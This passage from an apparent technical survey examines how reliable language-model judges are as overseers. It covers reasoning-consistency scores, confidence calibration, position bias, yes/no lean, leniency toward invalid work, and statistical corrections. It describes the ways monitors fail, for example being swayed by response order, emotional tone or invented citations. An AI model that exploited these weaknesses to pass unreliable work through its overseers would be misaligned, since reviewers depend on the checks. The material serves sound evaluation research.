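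In one example, the judge checks three claims about a job applicant. The résumé supports the claims about Python experience and a certificate but doesn't mention leading a team of 12, so the judge answers "No". Two of the three claims passed, so the margin is 0.67. By the definition above, alignment should be 0.33, because only one step points to "No", but the paper gives 0.67. The verdict is correct, because one invented claim is enough for a "No", yet it gets less than full alignment either way, so alignment is only a rough sign of faulty reasoning.

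The next table compares how well VERDI and the probability of the verdict token separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. In SummEval, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its article, and in FEVER whether evidence supported a claim.

| Judge | SummEval, token probability | SummEval, VERDI | FEVER, token probability | FEVER, VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
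| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |

All six AUROCs for the Qwen models' token probabilities are below 0.5, so wrong verdicts tended to get higher probabilities than correct ones, though two of the FEVER results are close to chance. The models' built-in reasoning mode was off, but they wrote out their analysis before the verdict.

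An overseer with labelled examples could reverse a ranking that is reliably wrong. For Qwen3.5 27B on SummEval, that would give an AUROC of 0.675, higher than VERDI's 0.637. Reversing the ranking would be risky on a new task, because the direction of the signal can change between tasks. The AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities was well below 0.5 on SummEval and slightly above 0.5 on FEVER.

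Token probabilities after written analysis aren't always this poor. On seven checks from a production system at Indeed, the job site where Qi and colleagues work, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.995. VERDI did better on three of the checks, mostly ones that compared details with a source document, worse on two, and about the same on the other two.

VERDI can't catch a mistake when the judge's reasoning consistently supports it. On FEVER, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8. The judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned coherently from the misreading.

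### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model reasons, it can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, but afterwards it can assess the particular answer it reached. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence number at both points.

Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. The training target for its confidence before each attempt is 0.6. The target for its confidence afterwards is 1 in the six correct attempts and 0 in the four wrong ones. The confidence before an attempt is an estimate of the model's success rate that takes little compute, and the overseer could otherwise learn that rate only by sampling and checking many attempts.

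The results for a 7-billion-parameter model on held-out math problems show that the timing and the target both matter. All the trained models also earned a reward for correct answers.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.208 | 0.644 |
| Correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 |
| Confidence after reasoning only, target 1 or 0 | 0.092 | 0.753 |
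| Both, each with its own target | 0.028 | 0.806 |

The last row reports the confidence after reasoning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, training only the confidence before reasoning gave a calibration error of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. Its stated confidence on every problem was apparently close to its average success rate.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. On the math problems, the smaller model's calibration error was slightly lower with the swap. On three sets of questions unlike the training data, both models had lower errors with the matched targets. For example, the larger model's error on graduate-level science questions was 0.025 with the matched targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones.

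Reasoning changed the stated numbers only modestly. On those unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These models were answering questions, not judging other models' outputs. A judge trained this way would first estimate its chance of reaching the right verdict and then, after reaching one, estimate the chance that it was right.

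### Reasoning only where it is needed

An overseer can also use a quick probability to decide which items need reasoning. Subramanian tested this with *decision models*, which return a probability for a fixed set of answers in one pass and write no text. A decision model judged every item, and Opus 5.5 with reasoning then judged the items where the decision model's confidence was low. On LLMBar, sending 17% of items to Opus gave an accuracy of 91.7%, the same as using Opus for everything. On JudgeBench, accuracy was 92.3% even with 60% of items sent to Opus, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

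Another approach is to write one reference answer per question and check every response against it. GPT-5.6 wrote the short reference answers, and the decision models judged whether each response agreed with them. Eleven of the 14 decision models then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about level with GPT-5.6 judging with reasoning. Picking the best of 16 responses to a question this way cost about half a cent with one of the decision models, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. However, the decision model depends entirely on the reference, so one wrong reference can lead to wrong verdicts on all 16 responses.

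## How much does the order of the options change the verdict?

A judge that compares two responses may favor one because of its place in the prompt, a tendency called *position bias*. In multiple-choice questions, the same tendency leads a model to choose some letters too often. Having the judge reason first doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues found that written explanations made severe position bias more common in pairwise comparisons.

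### A place or a label

A judge that reverses its verdict when the options swap places may be biased toward the first position or toward its label, such as "A".

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two causes in 20 now-obsolete models. On questions whose correct answers were split equally among A, B, C and D, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised the model's accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%.

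To find the cause, they first shuffled the letters, so that "B" could stand next to any of the four options. They then removed the letters and had the models choose among the option texts. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across four groups of questions, those whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 5.5 points with the usual layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so this model's bias was mostly a preference for certain letters. Llama 30B remained clearly biased without letters, which suggests that it also preferred certain positions. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to consider the options without bias didn't help.

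An overseer who only wants to correct a comparison can usually ignore the distinction between a preference for a label and a preference for a position. If each label stays with its position, swapping the two options once reverses which option each preference favors.

### Adding the bias to the log-odds

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, model position bias as a constant that adds to the judge's log-odds. Let *q* be the judge's preference for response X over response Y based on their content, and *b* the bonus for whichever response comes first. The log-odds in favor of X are then

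$$\ell_{\text{X first}} = q + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{X second}} = q - b$$

The sign of *b* changes because Y gets the bonus when it comes first. Two readings are enough to solve for both unknowns:

$$q = \frac{\ell_{\text{X first}} + \ell_{\text{X second}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_{\text{X first}} - \ell_{\text{X second}}}{2}$$

Suppose the judge slightly prefers X, with *q* = 0.4, and has a position bias of *b* = 1.0.

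| | Log-odds for X | Probability for X | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 1.4 | 0.80 | X |
| X second | −0.6 | 0.35 | Y |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.4 | 0.60 | X |

An overseer who asks only once, with X first, gets 0.80 and can't tell whether it comes from a weak preference plus a bias or from a strong preference with no bias. The values *q* = 1.4 and *b* = 0 would also give 0.80.

In this model, the verdict flips exactly when *b* is larger than *q* in absolute value. Flips should therefore be most common when the two options are similar in quality, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest there. A judge's flip rate also depends on the test set, and will be higher on one with many close pairs.

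### Averaging before deciding

In the example, the two verdicts are X and Y, so an overseer who has only the verdicts sees a tie. The probabilities for X, 0.80 and 0.35, average 0.58, which still favors X.

If the additive model holds, averaging probabilities always picks the same response as averaging log-odds, but averaging probabilities pulls the score towards 0.5 as the bias grows. With *b* = 3.0, the two probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.07, which average 0.52, while the average of the log-odds would still correspond to 0.60. However, averaging log-odds requires precise readings near 0 and 1, where small differences in probability become large differences in log-odds.

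Wang and colleagues measured how much information is lost by combining the verdicts from the two orders instead of their probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation for each pair and then chose between "first is better", "second is better" and a tie. On RewardBench, combining its two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, while averaging the two probability distributions and choosing the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. On MT-Bench, the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%. The gain comes entirely from pairs where the two orders produced different verdicts, because the methods give the same result on all others.

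However, choosing a firm winner for these difficult pairs raised the mean squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner adds more error than a tie. When Wang and colleagues kept the average as a graded score, the error was 0.222 and the accuracy was no lower. An overseer who needs a probability should therefore not round the average to a verdict.

### When swapping doesn't help

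If the judge has no preference based on content, *q* is 0 and the averaged probability is 0.5 whatever the bias. Swapping removes the bias, but the result gives no reason to choose one option over the other.

Forced choices between two responses also can't show how often the judge would have called a tie, as Zhang and colleagues prove. A 60:40 split between X and Y is equally consistent with a judge that would never call a tie and with one that would call a tie in 90% of cases, favor X in 6%, and favor Y in 4%. Offering a tie as a third option solves this, and in their model it doesn't affect the log-odds between X and Y.

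Swapping the order and averaging can produce the wrong answer if the bias depends on the content. Suppose going first adds 1.0 to the log-odds for X but 2.0 to the log-odds for Y, perhaps because Y has a stronger opening. With *q* = 0.4, the log-odds for X are 1.4 when X comes first and −1.6 when Y does. They average −0.1, so the overseer picks Y even though *q* favors X. The overseer can't detect the error from the two readings, because *q* = −0.1 with a constant bias of 1.5 would produce the same numbers.

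Other biases depend on the response itself, and averaging over the two orders does not remove them. A judge biased toward long answers will favor the longer one in either position, so this preference has the same sign in both orders and becomes part of the measured *q*.

### How often do current judges flip?

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar. The flip rate, or how often the verdict changed when the options were reordered, was 32.0% for Qwen3 1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four MiniMax models. More accurate judges tended to flip less, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate.

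Part of that correlation is arithmetic because, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, a judge that flips on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders. A flip rate *f* therefore limits the judge's average accuracy over both orders to 1 − *f*/2, which is 84% for Qwen3 1.7B. Its measured accuracy was 46.3%, so most of its errors must have had other causes.

Flip rates from different setups are hard to compare. Villuri and colleagues also measured 32.0% on LLMBar, but with a different prompt and the larger Qwen3 8B. A forced read can also inflate the rate when the judge wouldn't have started its answer with a verdict.

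Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) use a different measure in *Reliability without Validity*. They showed 21 judges, including frontier models, the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and calculated how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B.

A small tilt doesn't guarantee a low flip rate, because flips towards the first place and flips towards the second cancel out. If a judge never calls a tie, its flip rate is at least twice its tilt, so the minimum would be about 17% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for Qwen3 8B. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't expose the effect of order, because even a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a tilt above 0.10.

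Ayyagari found that judges changed some verdicts when given the identical prompt again, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness, so some flips are not caused by order. These changes happened about equally often in both orders. The same candidate model won all ten reruns in either order, but it was from a stronger tier than its rival, so a bias that matters only for close pairs could have gone unnoticed.

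Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for such random changes. They sent 439 pairs to each judge twice in the same order and once with the responses swapped, then subtracted the verdict changes on repetition from those after the swap.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by swapping | Verdicts changed by repeating | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
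| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared from the 2026 judges on these pairs. For Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5, chance accounts for more of the changed verdicts than order does. The difference slightly understates the bias of inconsistent judges, because a random change sometimes undoes one that the swap caused. All of these judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so the token probabilities of a one-word verdict might not be as stable.

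### Other corrections and their costs

Asking about a pair of options in both orders doubles the number of calls. With four options, trying every order takes 24 calls, but rotating the options so that each one gets each letter once takes four.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called PriDe. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two factors, one for the letter and one for the content next to it:

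$$P(\text{letter } i) \propto \text{prior}(i) \times \text{preference for the option at } i$$

PriDe rotates the options on a small sample of questions, such as 5%. Across the rotations, each letter is paired with every option once, so when an overseer averages each letter's log-probability, the content contributes equally to all the letters. The remaining differences are the model's prior preference for each letter. The overseer can then correct the other 95% of questions, with one call each, by dividing this prior out of their probabilities. For 1,000 four-option questions, this takes 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 calls, instead of the 4,000 needed to rotate the options on every question. The method requires token probabilities but not correct answers.

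With two responses, the method amounts to estimating *b* on a sample and subtracting it from the other readings. This works only if the bias is nearly constant across pairs. If the average bias is 1.0 but a particular pair has *q* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2, the reading with X first is 0.6. Subtracting 1.0 gives −0.4, which reverses a correct verdict. The prior can also change with the prompt. Llama 30B was biased against option C when the prompt contained only the question, but toward it after five worked examples. An overseer should therefore estimate the prior again after changing the prompt.

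Another way to save calls is to swap the order only for close pairs. In the additive model, swapping moves the log-odds by 2*b*, so if *b* is never more than 1.0, a verdict with a probability above 0.88 can't flip. An earlier test of a decision model called Jev, cited by Lukassen and colleagues, fits this pattern. Reversing the order flipped 46% of the verdicts that Jev had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 with a probability of at least 0.9. *Will the Judge Flip?* tries to predict flips from the judge's activations in a single order, which could also save calls.

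Scoring each response in a separate prompt avoids order effects, since neither response comes first. It takes two calls, as swapping does, but the judge can't compare the responses directly, and written ratings often tie. Whether separate scoring is worthwhile depends on the judge. In Wang and colleagues' tests without explanations, Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate on RewardBench when it scored responses separately (79.3%) than when it chose between them in both orders (68.6%), while GPT-4o was more accurate when it chose between them (90.5%, against 88.0%).

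Developers who train their own judge can also reward it for reaching the same verdict in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues did this with J1, and they also rewarded correct verdicts. The reward for correctness is essential because a judge rewarded only for consistency could earn the full reward by always choosing the longer response.

### Decision models and LLM judges on the same tests

The decision models that Subramanian used for quick verdicts are also called *typed decision models*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes three kinds of question for Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Depending on the question, the models return the probability of yes, a distribution over options, or an expected score on an ordered scale. Most typed decision models are fine-tuned language models. The Decider, for example, is a version of Qwen3.8 27B.

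Lukassen and colleagues compared eight decision models with the seven LLM judges in the table above. They used CALM, a catalogue of twelve judge biases from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its tests change a prompt in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, for example by adding an invented citation, and check whether the verdict changes. Nine of the twelve biases apply to decision models, and Lukassen and colleagues added three tests of their own. They called a judge biased on a test if it clearly reacted wrongly to more than 5% of prompts, beyond the changes expected from chance.

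| Change to the prompt | Decision models with a bias (of 8) | 2026 LLM judges with a bias (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses swapped | 8 | 0 |
| Emotional tone added to a response | 8 | 5 |
| Invented citation on the better response | 7 | 5 |
| Invented citation on the worse response | 7 | 3 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse response | 5 | 0 |
| Worse response credited to a famous model | 3 | 0 |
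| Padding added to the better response | 3 | 5 |

Swapping the order of the responses changed between 8 and 24 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, depending on the decision model. The cause isn't clear, but it could be the fine-tuning, the lack of a written explanation or the way the verdict is read. Clef, a decision model built on Qwen3.8 27B, changed 13.9% of its verdicts after a swap, close to the 14.8% for Qwen3.8 itself. Clef's measured bias is larger because Qwen3.8 often changed its verdict when a comparison was repeated in the same order, and Clef never did.

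Across all twelve tests, the median decision model made 11.5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance, modestly more than the 9.7 made by the median 2026 LLM judge. The LLM judge cost 37 times as much, so a decision model is still far cheaper even when asked in both orders. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders removed the position bias but changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only one model clearly improved.

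Swapping the order of the options doesn't correct for the effect of tone, which was the largest. When the better response had an emotional tone, the median accuracy of the decision models fell from 99% to 42%, and that of the 2026 LLM judges from 97% to 30%. Some of this drop may reflect reasonable judgment, because the original responses in this test differed mainly in clarity, and GPT-4 Turbo may have made them less clear when it wrote the emotional versions.

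A second judge of the other kind offers limited protection, because both kinds tend to fail on the same prompts. Rao and Callison-Burch found that in the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent.

The better-calibrated models weren't consistently less biased either. On the 439 pairs, the decision models' calibration error ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. D1, the best calibrated, had an average amount of bias over the twelve tests. Solar Decide, the worst calibrated, had the least measured bias, but its bias is hard to measure because it changed about one verdict in ten on repetition. Across the eight models, the correlation between calibration error and bias was weak and changed sign between the two datasets, though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

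A biased judge can be well calibrated because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose it gives a score of 0.80 to two groups of verdicts of equal size. In one group, 90% are right but an unfavorable order has lowered the scores, and in the other, 70% are right but a favorable order has raised them. Overall, 80% of the verdicts are right, so the calibration is perfect even though the order has shifted every score by 10 points.

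## How far do judges lean towards yes or no, and can it be corrected?

A judge that answers "Yes" too often to "Is this answer correct?" may favor the word "yes" whatever the question is, or it may be lenient, approving bad work however the question is worded. These two faults need different corrections.

To tell them apart, the overseer can reverse the question so that "Yes" reports a fault. Suppose four judges assess the same incorrect answer:

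| Judge | "Is this answer correct?" | "Does this answer contain an error?" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | Yes |
| Leans towards "yes" | Yes | Yes |
| Leans towards "no" | No | No |
| Lenient | Yes | No |

The two judges that lean towards a word contradict themselves, so the overseer can detect their bias without knowing whether the answer is correct. The lenient judge is consistent, so the overseer can detect its leniency only with labelled examples.

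The same test works on token probabilities. Let *q* be the judge's log-odds that the answer is correct, based on its content, *v* a constant bonus for approval (leniency) and *w* a constant bonus for the word "yes". The log-odds of "Yes" are then

$$\ell_{\text{correct?}} = q + v + w, \qquad \ell_{\text{error?}} = -(q + v) + w$$

Half the sum of the two readings is *w*, and half the difference is *q* + *v*. If the judge puts 0.80 on "Yes" for the first question and 0.55 for the second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.20. The lean towards "yes", *w*, is then 0.79, and the corrected log-odds, *q* + *v*, are 0.59, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64. The arithmetic is the same as for swapping two responses. This correction doesn't remove leniency, because *q* and *v* always appear as a sum.

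### Which way do models lean?

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this tendency, using nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. With a neutral prompt, for example, the models classified a clause as "Valid" or "Void". Other prompts were worded "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

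In English, changing the neutral question to "Is this clause valid?" raised the number of negative answers by between 31% and 203%. On the "disagree" question, four of the five models also said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option (such as "Void") in the neutral version. Braun concluded that models, unlike people, lean towards the word "no" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

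A stricter check of Braun's counts gives the opposite result. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, so those answers should be compared with choices of the first option in the neutral version. All five models said "no" less often than they chose that option. The lean can also be measured without the neutral version. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so "yes" should make up half of its answers to the two questions. There were 3,394 English items.

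| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Share of "yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

By this measure, four models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o barely leans. The extra "no" answers to the plain question may have another cause. For instance, the neutral prompt always listed the positive option first, so a preference for the first option would have reduced the number of negative answers to that prompt.

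Other studies disagree about the direction of the bias too. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) found a highly variable bias across 16 open models, while *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" in 12 models. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) also found a lean towards negative answers on complex reasoning tasks.

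Whether a judge leans towards yes or no probably depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic questions in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. One question states that someone must be at a party and asks whether it is true that this person is probably there. Changing "true" to "false" reverses the right answer. They measured the lean as accuracy where "Yes" is right minus accuracy where "No" is right, so a model that always says "Yes" scores +1. Scores ran from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than a coin flip both where "Yes" was right and where "No" was right. They turned reasoning off where they could, so the figures apply to quick verdicts.

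Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the reversed question depended heavily on the wording. It was right 78.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". The share of "Yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, which makes "Yes" ambiguous. An overseer should name the fault directly, as in "Does this answer contain an error?"

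Reversing a question can fail to reveal a bias, even when the reversal is well worded. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the pull of the word "yes" from a pull towards affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang used neutral labels such as A and B for the two verdicts, and varied the labels, their order and the direction of the question independently. Ten frontier models answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 in the ordinary reversed-question test, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its place in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 in that test, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming the question. A reluctance to use the word "yes" may have hidden this pull in the yes/no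 format.

The biases Huang measured were largest on dilemmas where the model had no clear preference. Biases towards particular words and positions mostly shrank when models reasoned at length, and Luna's bias towards affirming fell to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting. Huang also removed the answer options, had the models state their decisions in free text, and used a second model to classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies. Removing the options avoids the bias they introduce, but the overseer no longer gets a yes/no probability.

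### Judges that approve bad work

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of leniency. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, and each model judged the feedback from all 14. People labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this leniency, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%), but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges.

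Jain and colleagues didn't reverse the question, so a preference for the word "valid" could explain part of the result, although the judges wrote an analysis before each verdict. A low rejection rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a judge's standard is generous, because a judge will also approve a wrong answer if it overlooks the error.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate a judge's mistakes from its leniency. It assumes that the judge tracks the truth with probability *P*<sub>c</sub> and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability *P*<sub>+</sub>. For Llama 3 70B, judging trivia answers against a list of accepted answers, the estimates were *P*<sub>c</sub> = 0.87 and *P*<sub>+</sub> = 0.90. The judge was therefore very lenient when it wasn't tracking the truth, but it would approve only (1 − 0.87) × 0.90, or about 12%, of wrong answers.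 Leniency causes many more errors on a task like code feedback, where the judge has no answer key and is more often unsure.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge approves 96% of the correct answers and 75% of the incorrect ones. It then reports a pass rate of

$$0.80 \times 0.96 + 0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.918$$

or 91.8%. Improvements also look smaller than they are. If the model's true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the reported rate rises only from 91.8% to 93.9%.

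An overseer who knows the judge's error rates can undo this. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the judge approves, *b* the share of incorrect answers that it approves, *p* the reported pass rate and θ the true one. Then *p* = *a*θ + *b*(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.918 - 0.75}{0.96 - 0.75} = 0.80$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which dates from 1978, and adds a confidence interval. It also shows that the raw rate can also be too low. With these error rates, this happens once the true accuracy passes 94.9%, because the judge then wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly approves.

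The formula divides by *a* − *b*, so a lenient judge makes the result imprecise. Here the difference is 0.21, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. The overseer also has to estimate *a* and *b* from labelled answers. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect examples, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% ± 17 points, however many answers the judge scores. If the overseer ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the model, the interval would be about ± 6 points.

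For a judge this lenient, the correction therefore makes sense mainly when the overseer can reuse the error rates for many evaluated models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a new model is also 80% correct, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge approves 85% of them. The judge then approves 93.8% of the model's answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives 89.5%, still well above the true 80%.

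If the error rates stay the same, an overseer who only wants to rank models doesn't need the correction, because a higher true pass rate always gives a higher reported one. Thakur and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a poor judge of individual answers, ranked nine models almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.98).

### Using several judges

Jain and colleagues extended the formula to many judges. For each pair of a judge and an evaluated model, the predicted pass rate is *a*θ + *b*(1 − θ), where *a* and *b* depend on the judge and θ depends on the evaluated model. They used 14 judges and 14 evaluated models, which gave 196 observed pass rates. From these they estimated 42 unknowns (14 values of θ and two error rates for each judge).

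The observed pass rates alone don't determine these values. A pass rate of 91.8% could come from a model that is 80% correct and a lenient judge, or from a model that is 91.8% correct and a perfect judge. Jain and colleagues therefore penalized estimates that differed from the human labels, and put the most weight on how often each judge rejects invalid feedback.

| Method | Largest error in the estimated pass rate |
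|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Regression, no human labels | 15.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 points |
| Regression, labels for five evaluated models | 1.2 points |

The best result required people to label all the feedback from five models, and the test was on the sixth. The regression also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every evaluated model, and the data covers only one kind of task.

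The four-objection rule's pass rate is close to the true share of valid feedback because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. The rule rejects only 30.9% of invalid feedback and wrongly rejects 4.5% of valid feedback, which is far more common. A developer can use the pass rate to compare models, but an overseer who relied on the rule to block bad feedback would let more than two-thirds of it through.

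### Estimating the lean without labels

Correcting individual scores requires an estimate of the bias in each one. *Contextual calibration*, from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), estimates this bias by giving the model an input without content. In one example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being a positive review. Zhao and colleagues treated this as the model's prior for "positive", divided each answer's probability by its prior, and chose the answer with the largest result.

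Suppose a judge puts 0.80 on "Yes" for an empty item and 0.70 on "Yes" for a real one. Dividing by the priors and rescaling gives

$$\frac{0.70/0.80}{0.70/0.80 + 0.30/0.20} = \frac{0.875}{2.375} \approx 0.37$$

The judge answered "Yes", but with a probability below its default of 0.80, so the corrected verdict is "No". The correction subtracts ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 from every log-odds score.

Using an empty item to correct a judge's lean assumes that the judge treats the item as neutral, which is doubtful when the prompt has two parts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that putting "N/A" in both the question and the answer made a model more likely to say that they matched. A judge might just as reasonably say that "N/A" is not a correct answer. The correction would then treat a sound verdict as a lean towards "No" and raise all the other scores.

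Zhou and colleagues proposed *batch calibration*, which estimates the prior from real items instead. The overseer averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of unlabelled items, then subtracts that average from each item's value. If four items have log-odds of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the average is 1.0 and the corrected values are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The correction raises the number of "No" answers from one to two.

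Batch calibration works best when the batch contains about as many correct as incorrect answers, because the average log-odds can be high either when the judge is biased towards yes or when most of the answers are correct. Suppose an unbiased judge sees a batch in which 90% of the answers are correct, and the average log-odds are 1.6. Subtracting that average moves a correct answer with log-odds of 1.0 to −0.6, so the overseer rejects it. Batches in oversight often contain many good outputs and few bad ones.

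In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova avoid the problem by averaging over a small labelled set, split evenly between yes and no. About 100 items were enough. The labels fix where the midpoint should be, so this also removes the constant part of any leniency. The table shows accuracy on three sets of yes/no questions, each split evenly between the two answers.

| Model and test | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | Balanced labelled set |
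|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base, reading | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reading | 86.6% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, arithmetic | 78.8% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, world knowledge | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

The base model gains far more than the instruction-trained one, which had less bias to remove. Batch calibration also benefits from the even split, so it would probably do worse on an overseer's usual mix of outputs.

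Corrections rarely carry over to new settings. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. That happened in 10% of transfers to another model in the same family, 10% of transfers to another prompt and 22% of transfers to another dataset.

Pairing each question with its reverse requires neither labels nor a balanced batch, and it measures the lean separately for each item. But it doubles the number of calls and assumes the two questions are exact opposites. For example, an answer that is incomplete but contains no false statement might deserve "No" to both.

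### Fitting a slope and an intercept

The methods so far mainly shift the scores. A judge's probabilities can also be too extreme, which a shift doesn't fix. *Platt scaling* handles both by fitting two numbers to labelled examples, a slope *a* and an intercept *b* (unrelated to the approval rates above):

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

A slope below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and a negative intercept lowers them all. If the scores are already calibrated, the fit should return a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, which leaves them unchanged.

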